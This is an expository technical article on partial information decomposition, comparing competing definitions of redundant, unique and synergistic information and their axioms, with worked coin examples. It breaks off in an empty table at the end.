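# Partial information decomposition of redundant and synergistic information in neural networks

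## Splitting the information that several units carry about a target

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory for describing how several variables, individually and together, carry information about another variable. Williams and Beer introduced it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). The variables that carry the information are called sources, and the variable it is about is called the target. In a brain recording, the sources might be neurons and the target a picture shown to the animal. In an artificial network, the sources might be hidden units and the target the correct label of an image.

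Information is redundant when each of several sources provides it on its own, unique when one source provides it and the other does not, and synergistic when it is available only from the sources together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy and redundancy with letters. An encrypted letter and a second letter containing the key carry a message synergistically, since neither reveals it alone. Two copies of the same unencrypted letter carry it redundantly. Someone who receives both letters learns the same message in either case, so a measure of the total information cannot distinguish the two.

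### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable $X$ is the uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. In *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, Timme and Lapish (2018) suggest thinking of entropy as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find a variable's value.

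Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X|Y)$$

Here $H(X|Y)$ is the average entropy that remains in $X$ once $Y$ is known. Timme and Lapish use the example of two coins that both land heads 40% of the time, both land tails 40% of the time, and land in each of the two mismatched combinations 10% of the time. Each coin alone is fair, so it has 1 bit of entropy. Seeing the second coin lets an observer guess the first correctly 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty (the tutorial gives 0.73, a rounding error). The mutual information between the coins is therefore about 0.28 bits. Mutual information is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

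Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y|Z)=H(X|Z)-H(X|Y,Z)$, is the information $Y$ adds about $X$ when $Z$ is already known. It can be smaller or larger than the unconditional mutual information $I(X;Y)$. If three fair coins always land alike, any two share 1 bit, but they share nothing given the third, because the third determines both. It is larger when two fair coins are independent and a third shows heads exactly when at least one of them does. The first two coins share no information on their own, but they share 0.19 bits given the third. When the third shows heads, the first two cannot both be tails, so a tail on one implies a head on the other.

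### Three systems and four atoms

The next three systems come from Williams and Beer. Here, every variable that isn't constant is a fair coin flip. In the first, both sources are copies of the target. In the second, one source is a copy of the target and the other is constant. In the third, the sources are two independent coins and the target is their exclusive-or (XOR, or parity), which is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ.

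| System | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources copy the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | redundant |
| Only the first source matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | unique to the first |
| Target is the XOR of the sources | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergistic |

*Bits and Pieces* (Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh, 2020) explains the unusual XOR row in terms of odds. Before either coin is seen, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first coin is heads, the two remaining outcomes, heads-heads and heads-tails, give different targets, so the odds are still even. Seeing the second coin as well determines the target, but the second coin alone would also have left the odds even.

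PID writes the joint mutual information as a sum of non-overlapping parts, called atoms. Two sources have four of them: redundant information $R$, the unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$ of each source, and synergistic information $S$. Three equations tie the atoms to Shannon's quantities:

$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1$$
$$I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

Anyone with the joint probabilities can compute the left-hand sides. But there are three equations and four unknowns, so one unknown stays free. Once somebody supplies a value for $R$, the rest follows by subtraction: $U_1=I(X_1;Y)-R$, likewise $U_2$, and

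$$S=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-I(X_1;Y)-I(X_2;Y)+R$$

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2012) point out in *Shared Information* that a formula for the unique or the synergistic part would work equally well as a starting point.

This problem does not appear in the three systems in the table, because each has only one solution if no atom may be negative. In the XOR row, for instance, $R+U_1=0$ forces both terms to zero, so the whole bit has to be synergy. Most systems have more than one solution. Suppose the two fair coins are now the sources, and the target is the coin that shows heads whenever either of them does. Each source alone provides 0.311 bits about the target, and together they provide 0.811. One solution has no redundancy, 0.311 bits of unique information in each source and 0.189 bits of synergy. Another has 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Any redundancy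 between 0 and 0.311 bits also satisfies all three equations without a negative atom. Shannon's theory gives no way to choose among these solutions. Choosing one requires a redundancy function, a rule that assigns an amount of shared information to the sources, and the choice of rule fixes every atom.

The equations do fix the difference $S-R$, which is 0.189 bits in this example whatever the rule. Long before PID, researchers in neuroscience used this difference, called interaction information, to measure synergy. Williams and Beer object that it confounds synergy with redundancy. A value of zero may mean that a system has neither, or that it has plenty of both in equal amounts. With three sources, even the sign doesn't show whether a system is synergistic or redundant. The interaction information is +1 bit both when the target is the parity of three independent coins, which is maximally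 synergistic, and when three sources all copy the target, which is maximally redundant.

Conditional mutual information mixes atoms too. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

$$I(X_1;Y|X_2)=U_1+S$$

People usually condition on the second source to remove the redundancy, but doing so also adds the synergy. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) showed that this matters in practice for transfer entropy, a popular measure of influence between signals. Transfer entropy is the mutual information between one signal's past and another signal's next state, given that other signal's own past. In recordings of heart rate and breathing from a patient with sleep apnea, the unique part of the transfer was consistent with zero in both directions. The measure had picked up synergy instead, because heart rate helped to predict the next state of the breathing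 only in combination with the breathing's present state.

The split also depends on which variable is the target, unlike mutual information, which is symmetric. In one example from Williams and Beer's 2010 paper, the target takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The first source is on only when the target is 2, and the second only when it is 1, so both are needed to confirm a 0, and Williams and Beer find a third of a bit of synergy. If the first source becomes the target instead, there is no synergy, because the old target alone determines it completely.

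### More than two sources

The shortage of equations is much worse with three sources. Gutknecht and colleagues count 18 atoms but only seven mutual informations, one for each non-empty group of sources. The extra atoms mix redundancy and synergy in ways that cannot occur with two sources. For example, some information may be available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 together. Or suppose three people hold pieces of a secret that any two of them can reconstruct but no one can reconstruct alone. The secret is then redundant among the three pairs and synergistic within each pair.

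Williams and Beer found a systematic way to list these possibilities. Here {1} stands for source 1 alone, {23} for sources 2 and 3 together, and {1}{23} for the collection of those two groups, which represents the information available from either one. The secret above belongs to {12}{13}{23}. Some collections are unnecessary. For example, {1}{12} represents the same information as {1}, because the pair provides everything that source 1 does. Only the collections in which no group contains another are needed. Two sources have four of these, {1}{2}, {1}, {2} and {12}, which correspond to redundancy, the two unique parts and synergy. Three sources have 18, and four have 166.

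The collections also have an order. A collection $\alpha$ lies below a collection $\beta$ if every group in $\beta$ contains some group in $\alpha$:

$$\alpha\preceq\beta\iff\text{for every } B\in\beta \text{ there is an } A\in\alpha \text{ with } A\subseteq B$$

This ordering is called the redundancy lattice, and roughly, information lower in it is easier to get. When $\alpha$ is below $\beta$, an observer who holds any group in $\beta$ also holds some group in $\alpha$, and so has access to whatever the groups in $\alpha$ have in common. For three sources, the bottom node is {1}{2}{3}, the information that every source provides by itself, and the top node is {123}, the full set. In between, {1}{2} lies below {1}{23}, which lies below {1}.

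A redundancy function $I_\cap$ gives each node a number, but the number is cumulative. The information that sources 1 and 2 share includes whatever all three sources share. So the amount at a node is the sum of the atoms $I_\partial$ at that node and at all nodes below it:

$$I_\cap(\alpha;Y)=\sum_{\beta\preceq\alpha} I_\partial(\beta;Y)$$

To recover the atoms, start at the bottom and subtract on the way up: the atom at a node is the cumulative amount there minus all the atoms at the nodes below it. Mathematicians call this Möbius inversion. At the bottom there is nothing to subtract, so the atom at {1}{2}{3} is just the redundancy of the three sources. The atom at {1}{2} is the redundancy of sources 1 and 2 minus that bottom atom. For {1}{23}, three nodes lie below: {1}{2}, {1}{3} and the bottom one. Subtracting their atoms and collecting terms (leaving out the target for brevity) gives

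$$I_\partial(\{1\}\{23\})=I_\cap(\{1\}\{23\})-I_\cap(\{1\}\{2\})-I_\cap(\{1\}\{3\})+I_\cap(\{1\}\{2\}\{3\})$$

The last term is added back because the two middle terms both contain the bottom atom, so subtracting them removes it once too often. With two sources, the same procedure gives the subtractions in the previous section. Gutknecht and colleagues stress that the inversion has exactly one solution for any function on the lattice, so the only difficulty is choosing $I_\cap$.

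The decomposition is also hard to apply to many sources because the number of atoms grows so quickly. It is two less than the corresponding Dedekind number, which gives 7,579 atoms for five sources and more than $5\times10^{22}$ for eight. The Dedekind numbers are known only up to the ninth term, according to *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024). Most applications have stopped at two or three sources. Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024), in *The Fast Möbius Transform*, derived a direct formula for the plus and minus signs, so the analyst doesn't have to solve the whole system of equations. They used it to decompose the information that five frequency bands of brain activity carry about the brain's large-scale organisation. The formula helps with four or five sources, but not with a layer of a thousand units unless the analyst first picks out pairs or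 groups units together.

### The Williams–Beer axioms

Williams and Beer proposed three axioms that a redundancy function should satisfy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) sets them out compactly. Let $A_1,\dots,A_k$ be groups of sources.

Symmetry requires that the order of the groups make no difference to $I_\cap$. Self-redundancy requires that the redundancy of a single group with itself be its ordinary mutual information with the target:

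$$I_\cap(A;Y)=I(A;Y)$$

Monotonicity requires that adding a group never increase the redundancy, and that it change nothing if the new group contains one already there:

$$I_\cap(A_1,\dots,A_k;Y)\le I_\cap(A_1,\dots,A_{k-1};Y),\quad\text{with equality if } A_{k-1}\subseteq A_k$$

Self-redundancy connects the decomposition to Shannon information. Applied to {1}, {2} and {12}, it yields the three equations for two sources. The equality in the third axiom justifies dropping the superfluous collections. Together, the axioms imply that redundancy is never negative and never larger than the information in the least informative group. These bounds are sometimes enough to determine the whole decomposition. For example, if the target is the parity of three independent coins, no single coin or pair provides any information about it, so $I_\cap$ must be zero at every node except the top, and the full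 bit is assigned to the atom {123}.

The axioms usually don't determine the redundancy uniquely. In the example with the "either coin" target, they allow any value from 0 to 0.311 bits, the same range as before. They also don't guarantee local positivity, the requirement that no atom be negative. Suppose that source 1 shares 0.5 bits with each of sources 2 and 3, that all three share nothing, and that source 1 shares 0.6 bits with the pair {23}. These values satisfy monotonicity because they never decrease going up the lattice, yet the formula for the atom {1}{23} gives 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.4 bits.

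The axioms are also disputed. Gutknecht and colleagues derive symmetry, self-redundancy and the equality condition from the idea that atoms are parts of a whole, but reject the inequality in monotonicity. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best.

### Networks, ablation and patching

Many units in a brain area or a network layer respond to the same input, and measuring them one at a time gives a poor picture of what they carry together. Two neurons that each provide half a bit about a stimulus may provide the same half bit or different halves. Two units that each provide nothing alone may jointly determine the answer, as in XOR, and a search for informative single units would miss both. Gutknecht and colleagues also propose a more theoretical use for the decomposition, in which researchers state a theory of neural processing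 as a goal, such as maximising redundancy while allowing some unique information, and then check whether a real circuit works toward that goal.

All of these quantities are calculated from the observed joint probabilities of sources and target. Researchers who want to know what a unit does in an artificial network usually intervene instead. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a fixed or uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and measures the change in the network's output. Activation patching replaces the activation with the same unit's value on another input. In a language model, for example, an experimenter might run two prompts that differ in one name, copy a unit's activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the output moves towards the first prompt's answer.

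The information that units carry about a target in observed data can differ from their causal effects on it. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, argues that joint probabilities alone do not determine the effects of an intervention, and therefore decomposes causal effects directly, on the same lattice. Williams and Beer (2011) give a small example in which two binary signals are perfectly synchronised and a third copies the first with a delay of one step. Decomposing the observed data gives only redundancy, because the first two signals predict the third equally well, but only interfering with the first would change the third.

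## Two independent bits: competing definitions of redundancy

Liardi and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about PID to a system they call the two-bit copy, in which the sources are two independent fair coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each coin provides 1 bit about the target, and both together provide 2. The three equations only require that $S-R=2-1-1=0$, so redundancy and synergy must be equal, and any value from 0 to 1 bit keeps all four atoms non-negative. The obvious decomposition sets redundancy and synergy to 0 and gives each source one unique bit. Published definitions of redundancy give 0, 1 and values in between.

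### Four definitions applied to the copy

Williams and Beer supplied the first redundancy function, $I_{\min}$. It starts from the information a source provides about one particular outcome $y$ of the target, called specific information:

$$I(Y{=}y;X_i)=\sum_{x}p(x|y)\log_2\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}$$

For each outcome, take the source that provides least, then average over the outcomes:

$$I_{\min}(X_1,X_2;Y)=\sum_y p(y)\min_i I(Y{=}y;X_i)$$

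In the copy, whichever pair of results occurs has probability 1/4 before either coin is seen and 1/2 after one is seen. Each coin therefore provides 1 bit about every outcome, and the redundancy is 1 bit. Subtraction then leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

Minimum mutual information (MMI) ignores the individual outcomes and takes the smaller of the two totals:

$$R_{\text{MMI}}=\min_i I(X_i;Y)$$

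MMI also gives 1 bit for the copy, but it can differ from $I_{\min}$. In Williams and Beer's example with a three-valued target, one source shows whether the target is 2 and the other shows whether it is 1, so each provides 0.918 bits. MMI counts all 0.918 bits as redundant, while $I_{\min}$ counts only 0.585 because the sources are most informative about different outcomes.

BROJA takes its name from the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, who published it in 2014. It defines unique information first. Let $\Delta_P$ be the set of all joint distributions $Q$ in which each source has the same joint probabilities with the target as in the real system. The relation between the two sources is free to vary. The unique information of source 1 is the least it can add to source 2 anywhere in this set:

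$$U_1=\min_{Q\in\Delta_P} I_Q(X_1;Y|X_2)$$

In the copy example, the target determines both coins, so $\Delta_P$ contains only the real distribution. Under that distribution, each coin provides one bit about the target that the other doesn't, so there are two bits of unique information and no redundancy or synergy.

The shared-exclusions measure $I_{sx}$, which Makkeh and colleagues proposed in 2021, works outcome by outcome. Suppose an observer learns only that the first source has its actual value *or* the second does. This statement excludes just those possibilities that both sources exclude. The redundancy is the average change it makes to the log-probability of the true target value:

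$$I_{sx}(X_1,X_2;Y)=\sum_{x_1,x_2,y}p(x_1,x_2,y)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid X_1{=}x_1\text{ or }X_2{=}x_2)}{p(y)}$$

If both coins land heads, the first excludes the two pairs that start with tails and the second excludes the two that end with tails. Both exclude tails-tails. Excluding only that pair raises the probability of heads-heads from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of $\log_2(4/3)\approx0.415$ bits. The other three outcomes give the same number by symmetry. So 0.415 bits are redundant, each source has 0.585 unique bits, and the synergy is 0.415 bits.

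### The AND gate

The next example uses the same coins, but the target is a yes/no variable that is "yes" only when both land heads. This AND gate is the earlier "either coin" example with heads and tails swapped, so each source again provides 0.311 bits about the target, and both together provide 0.811 bits.

Both coins have the same relationship to the target, so they provide the same specific information about every outcome. $I_{\min}$ and MMI therefore both give a redundancy of 0.311 bits. BROJA gives the same value for a different reason. Here $\Delta_P$ contains other distributions besides the real one, including one in which the coins always match: they are both tails with answer "no" half the time, both heads with answer "yes" a quarter of the time, and both heads with answer "no" the remaining quarter. Each coin on its own has the same joint probabilities with the answer as in the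 real AND gate. Since the coins are identical in this distribution, neither adds information to the other, and the unique information is zero.

$I_{sx}$ gives a smaller value, averaging 0.123 bits over the four outcomes. When the coins match, excluding the one pair that both coins rule out raises the probability of the correct answer, which contributes 0.415 bits. When they differ, the exclusion lowers that probability, which contributes −0.170 bits. For example, if the result is heads-tails, the excluded pair is tails-heads, and "no" has probability 2/3 among the remaining three pairs, down from 3/4.

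| Measure | Copy: $R$ | each $U$ | $S$ | AND: $R$ | each $U$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\min}$ and MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $I_{sx}$ | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |

### The same amount or the same content

Harder and colleagues soon objected that $I_{\min}$ counts equal amounts of information as redundant even when the content differs, and argued that only shared content should count. For example, two independent coins provide the same amount of information about the pair, but each provides it about a different coin. The identity property they proposed says that if the target is a copy of the two sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between them.

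$$I_\cap(X_1,X_2;(X_1,X_2))=I(X_1;X_2)$$

The mutual information between the coins is zero if they are independent. If they match 80% of the time, it is 0.278 bits, while $I_{\min}$ and MMI still give 1 bit of redundancy.

Their own measure shows what they meant by content. An observer who sees the first coin land heads believes the target is equally likely to be heads-heads or heads-tails. The measure approximates that belief using only mixtures of the beliefs that the second coin can produce. The closest mixture is uniform over all four pairs, which is what the observer believed before seeing either coin. The mixture therefore captures none of what the first coin reveals, so the redundancy is zero.

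Comparing the copy with another system makes the objection more concrete. Let the first source consist of two bits, $a$ and $b$, the second of $a$ and $c$, and the target of $a$ and the parity of $b$ and $c$. Both sources contain $a$, and neither alone gives any information about the parity, so one bit is plainly redundant and the other synergistic. Yet each source provides 1 bit about the target and both together provide 2, as in the copy, so no rule that uses only these three numbers can separate the two systems. MMI is such a rule, and it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for both. $I_{\min}$ uses more than these numbers but gives the same answer, while BROJA separates the two systems.

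MMI's behaviour follows from simple algebra. Suppose source 1 provides no more than source 2. Then $R=I(X_1;Y)$, and the equations for two sources leave

$$U_1=0,\qquad U_2=I(X_2;Y)-I(X_1;Y),\qquad S=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-I(X_2;Y)$$

At least one unique atom is zero in every system, and both are zero when the sources are equally informative. Synergy is the joint information minus the larger of the two sources' individual information values. It is therefore everything the weaker source adds once the stronger is known, including any information that only the weaker source has.

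*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, November 2026) works out how far this can mislead. The data fix the net redundancy, $C=R-S$. For two sources, every decomposition without negative atoms has a redundancy between $\max(0,C)$ and the smaller of the two sources' individual mutual informations with the target. MMI always takes the upper limit, so it gives the largest redundancy, the largest synergy and the smallest unique atoms that any such decomposition allows. An information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi, a method for ranking the features of a predictive model, takes the lower limit, where redundancy and synergy are never both present.

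They then simulated about 600 systems with a binary target and two binary sources whose effects were additive on the logit (log-odds) scale. In 86% of them, MMI synergy exceeded 1% of the joint information. In 46%, MMI gave synergy despite there being no net synergy, so all of it came from the choice of definition. Across all the systems, the choice of definition accounted for 68% of MMI's synergy. The 86% figure depends on using the logit scale to define "no interaction", since the same models are generally not additive in probabilities. The 68% figure doesn't depend on that choice, because it is measured against the smallest synergy that a non-negative decomposition could give.

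MMI is easy to compute, works for any number of sources and never produces a negative atom. Barrett showed in 2015 that $I_{\min}$, BROJA, Harder's measure and MMI all coincide for jointly Gaussian variables and a one-dimensional target, so users with such data can choose MMI, the simplest, and get the same result. This agreement is weaker support for MMI than it sounds, because the four measures coincide at the upper end of the range. In one Gaussian example from Van Santen and colleagues, two independent sources correlate 0.6 and 0.5 with the target, and all four measures give 0.208 bits of redundancy and 0.357 bits of synergy, although net synergy is only 0.150 bits.

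### Decision problems and the Blackwell order

BROJA is based on how useful each source is for making decisions. Suppose someone must choose an action whose reward depends on the target, and can look at only one source. A source has unique information if there is some decision problem in which its holder can expect a higher reward than the holder of the other source. In the copy, one such problem is betting on the first coin, because someone who sees that coin always wins, while someone who sees the other wins half the time. In the AND gate, the two coins are equally useful for any bet on the output, so neither has unique information.

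David Blackwell's theorem in statistics turns this into a condition on probabilities. Source 1 is at least as useful as source 2 in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to source 1 can reproduce source 2's relation to the target:

$$\Pr(X_2{=}b\mid Y{=}y)=\sum_{a}\Pr(X_1{=}a\mid Y{=}y)\;k(a\to b)$$

Here $k(a\to b)$ is the probability that the noise turns the value $a$ into $b$, and it must not depend on the target. Under BROJA, source 2 has no unique information if and only if such a $k$ exists.

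The usual complaint about BROJA, which Liardi and colleagues report from several authors, is that it inflates the correlation between the sources. In the AND gate, for example, the coins are independent, but BROJA's zero for unique information comes from a hypothetical distribution in which they always match. A second example, from Van Santen and colleagues, is in some ways harder to dismiss. Two witnesses each report a fair coin flip correctly 90% of the time. In one version they pass on the same report, and in the other they make their errors independently. BROJA finds 0.531 bits of redundancy and no unique information in both versions. In the second, it counts the 0.211 bits gained from having two independent witnesses as synergy.

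Defenders of BROJA can answer that a person who sees only one source has no access to its relation with the other, so that relation should not affect how useful the source is. If one accepts this, BROJA is also the most cautious choice. Any measure that depends only on the two source–target relations must give the same redundancy throughout $\Delta_P$. To keep synergy non-negative everywhere in that set, this redundancy must be at least as large as the highest net redundancy found there, and BROJA assigns exactly this minimum. Ince challenged the premise by widening the decision problem to games, and found cases where unique information depends on more than the two source–target relations.

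BROJA is also limited to two sources. Kolchinsky (2022) uses the Blackwell order to define redundancy for any number of sources, as the most information about the target carried by any variable that can be reproduced from each source by adding noise. This definition gives zero for the copy, but subtracting on the lattice can then produce negative atoms. Kolchinsky therefore drops the subtraction. He defines the information in the union of the sources separately and derives synergy from that, so the parts no longer add up to the joint information.

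### Measures that allow misinformation

Mutual information is an average, and its individual terms can be negative. In the AND gate, seeing heads on the first coin lowers the probability of "no" from 3/4 to 1/2. If the answer then turns out to be "no", the coin has provided −0.585 bits, which is called misinformation. Pointwise measures define redundancy for each outcome separately and allow some of the resulting atoms to be negative.

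Ince's $I_{ccs}$ (2017) computes a local version of net redundancy for each outcome. It counts this value only when each source alone and the two together all shift the probability of the true target value in the same direction, and the local net redundancy has the matching sign. In the AND gate, only the outcome tails-tails contributes, which gives 0.104 bits. In the copy, the local net redundancy is zero for every outcome, so the redundancy is also zero.

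Finn and Lizier (2018) split each local term into an informative part, $\log_2 1/p(x)$, and a misinformative part, $\log_2 1/p(x|y)$. They define redundancy as the minimum informative part over the sources minus the minimum misinformative part. The copy has 1 bit of redundancy, as under $I_{\min}$. The AND gate has 0.561 bits, which is more than either source provides in total, so each source's unique information is −0.25 bits.

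In a case simpler than either gate, the target is the first coin alone and the second source is an unrelated coin. $I_{sx}$ still gives 0.415 bits of redundancy. Since the second coin provides no information about the target, its unique information must be −0.415 bits. Most people would want a measure to give zero for both the redundancy and the second coin's unique information. On 800 random distributions, Van Santen and colleagues found at least one negative atom in 26–97% of cases, depending on the pointwise measure and the type of distribution.

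Proponents of these measures reply that people accept negative terms inside ordinary mutual information, and that a negative atom also has a meaning. Finn and Lizier, and Makkeh and colleagues, interpret it as net misinformation. In their view, the unrelated coin does exclude some of the same possibilities as the informative one, and its negative unique atom cancels the redundant information attributed to it for doing so. Both measures keep the informative and misinformative parts in separate lattices, each with only non-negative atoms.

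But they are the only two of the 19 measures Liardi and colleagues compare that obey a chain rule for the target, by which the redundancy about a pair of variables is the redundancy about one plus the redundancy about the other given the first. $I_{sx}$ is also differentiable, so one can use it to adjust a system step by step towards a chosen mix of atoms.

### A measure that removes the link between the sources

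Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, avoid optimisation altogether. They replace source 1 with a stand-in, $X_1'$, that has the same relation to the target but is independent of source 2 once the target is known. The atoms then follow from ordinary Shannon quantities:

$$U_1=I(X_1';Y|X_2),\qquad R=I(X_1';X_2)$$

Liardi and colleagues describe this as an intervention in the style of Judea Pearl's do-calculus, the standard mathematics for the effects of setting a variable by hand. In the copy, the target determines the first coin, so the stand-in always equals that coin and the redundancy is zero. In the AND gate, the stand-in and the second coin match two-thirds of the time, because both tend to agree with the output. That gives 0.082 bits of redundancy, 0.230 bits of unique information in each source and 0.270 bits of synergy.

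Lyu and colleagues prove that their formula satisfies every axiom and property on their list, including additivity, continuity and zero redundancy for the copy. But the list does not require that two identical sources have no unique information, or that synergy be non-negative. Van Santen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the formula violates these two conditions. Both sources are the same bit, and the target is that bit with a 10% chance of being flipped. Each source provides 0.531 bits about the target, all of which should be redundant. The formula gives a redundancy of 0.320 bits, so each source has 0.211 bits of unique information and the synergy is −0.211 bits.

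This seems to disqualify the formula as a measure of unique information, at least when sources may be near-duplicates, as units in a network often are. An older measure by James and colleagues, based on adding dependencies between variables one at a time, avoids this problem. It equals the larger of Lyu's redundancy and the net redundancy of a model that keeps only pairwise relations. It agrees with Lyu's formula on both gates and gives the full 0.531 bits for the identical sources, but it has no closed formula because it requires fitting the pairwise model.

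### Source redundancy, mechanistic redundancy and relabelling

Harder and colleagues distinguished two origins of redundancy. Source redundancy comes from correlation between the sources, as when two neurons receive the same input, while mechanistic redundancy comes from how the target depends on the sources. The coins in the AND gate are independent, so any redundancy they have is mechanistic. If both land tails, for example, either one alone is enough to determine that the answer is "no".

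BROJA finds 0.311 bits of mechanistic redundancy in the AND gate but, awkwardly, none in the copy, which is a more detailed target because the pair of results determines the AND. Bertschinger and colleagues had criticized $I_{\min}$ for the same behavior, where adding detail to the target lowers the redundancy. This can't happen with MMI, since a more detailed target never reduces the information each source provides. The drop can still be interpreted sensibly, because "the first coin is tails" and "the second coin is tails" give the same information about the AND but different information about the pair.

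A deeper dispute is about how the outcomes are labelled. The four outcomes of the copy (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails) can be renamed A, B, C and D. Renaming leaves every probability unchanged, and statisticians normally require that it leave every measure unchanged too. But the intuition behind the identity property depends on seeing the target as two separate parts, one for each coin, and the letters don't show those parts. One source distinguishes {A, B} from {C, D}, the other distinguishes {A, C} from {B, D}, and when the outcome is A, both exclude D. Finn and Lizier conclude that the sources do share some information, and that treating the target as two separate parts assumes knowledge of how it was built.

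Chicharro draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if independent coins should share no information about their copy, then redundancy depends on what the target is made of and may legitimately change when the target is relabelled. Liardi and colleagues think this option deserves more attention, though relabelling doesn't affect any of the 19 measures in their review.

With two sources, a measure can meet both demands: BROJA does not depend on labels and still assigns zero redundancy to the copy. The demands conflict only when there are three or more sources and negative atoms are forbidden. The case for the identity property is strongest when the target's parts are physically real. For example, suppose two signals each depend on their own past and hardly at all on each other. If the sources are their present states and the target is their joint next state, an analysis that finds a large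 redundancy is clearly wrong.

### Choosing a measure

Liardi and colleagues checked each of the 19 measures against some 20 properties, supplying a proof or a counterexample wherever the literature had none. Every measure satisfies symmetry, self-redundancy and invariance under relabelling, but none is symmetric between sources and target. BROJA satisfies the most properties, 16, and $I_{ccs}$ the fewest, 5. These totals are a poor guide to quality, since many of the properties imply one another and $I_{ccs}$ and its relatives violate some of them by design. When Liardi and colleagues grouped the measures by their properties, the main division was between those that allow negative redundancy and those that do not.

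| Measure | Atoms never negative (two sources) | Independent bits share nothing about their copy | Defined for more than two sources | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\min}$ | yes | no | yes | yes |
| MMI | yes | no | yes | yes |
| BROJA | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Kolchinsky | no | yes | yes | no |
| $I_{ccs}$ | no | yes | yes | no |
| Finn and Lizier | no | no | yes | yes |
| $I_{sx}$ | no | no | yes | yes |
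| Lyu and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes |

Before choosing a definition, it helps to check whether the choice matters. For two sources, the redundancy in non-negative decompositions can vary over a range whose width is the smaller of the two sources' individual information about the target, minus $\max(0,C)$. The width is zero when one source provides no information, or none beyond what the other provides, and all non-negative decompositions then agree. It is 1 bit for the copy and 0.311 bits for the AND gate, in both cases equal to the information that one source provides alone, which is the maximum possible.

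If the range is wide, the next step is to decide what independent sources should share in the system being studied. The two signals with separate pasts should share nothing, which rules out $I_{\min}$, MMI and $I_{sx}$. It also helps to ask whether the sources jointly produce the target, as inputs to a gate do, or partially observe it, as neurons do a picture. Some apparent failures of a measure arise only from applying the intuition for one of these cases to the other.

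The choice of measure also depends on what a negative atom would mean for the question being studied. Negative atoms are not useful for measuring how much information a receiver could extract or transmit, but they may be useful for studying how each observation moves beliefs towards or away from the truth. If the target has several components that will be analysed one after another, the results add up to the redundancy about the whole target only if the measure satisfies the chain rule, and no such measure satisfies all of Williams and Beer's axioms.

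The BROJA measure and Lyu's measure each give a full decomposition only for two sources. Some definitions cover only discrete variables, and others only Gaussian ones. A discontinuous measure can jump when noisy or scarce data slightly shift the estimated probabilities.

Finally, the choice of measure should suit the claim. MMI is the non-negative measure most favourable to a claim that a system is synergistic, but it is the strictest test of a claim that a unit carries unique information. Van Santen and colleagues recommend publishing the width of the range next to any MMI or BROJA result, so that readers can see how much smaller the result could be under another definition.

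## Three bits tied by parity: why the axioms cannot all hold

With two sources, BROJA has no negative atoms and assigns no redundancy to independent bits when the target is their copy. With three sources, no measure that ignores how outcomes are labelled can have both properties. The XOR-source-copy system is enough to prove this. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, let $X_3$ be their XOR, and let the target be all three bits, $Y=(X_1,X_2,X_3)$. The four possible outcomes, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are equally likely, so the target has 2 bits of entropy.

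Any two of the three sources are independent and together determine the third. Each source alone provides 1 bit about the target, and each pair provides the full 2 bits.

### Deriving the negative atom

The first two bits of the target determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of sources 1 and 2: 00 becomes 000, 01 becomes 011, 10 becomes 101 and 11 becomes 110. These sources are independent, so the independent identity property gives them no redundancy. The same argument works for the other two pairs. Three sources cannot share more information than any two of them do, so $I_\cap(\{1\}\{2\}\{3\})$, at the bottom of the lattice, is zero as well.

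Next comes {1}{23}. Sources 2 and 3 together determine source 1, so they provide everything that source 1 provides, which is 1 bit. Subtracting what lies below gives

$$I_\partial(\{1\}\{23\})=1-0-0+0=1$$

By symmetry, {2}{13} and {3}{12} also hold 1 bit each.

The next node up is {12}{13}{23}, the information available from every pair. Each pair determines the whole target, so the cumulative amount is 2 bits. The three 1-bit atoms all lie below this node:

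$$I_\partial(\{12\}\{13\}\{23\})=2-(1+1+1)=-1$$

All the other atoms are zero, so the total is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, as it should be. The negative atom corrects an overcount. The identity property rules out any overlap between two sources, so the lattice counts three separate bits about a target that has only two.

The measures from the previous section treat this system very differently. BROJA is missing from the table because it covers only two sources. The values in the Kolchinsky column come from applying lattice subtraction to his redundancy function, though he rejects that step.

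| Atom | $I_{\min}$ and MMI | Kolchinsky | $I_{sx}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
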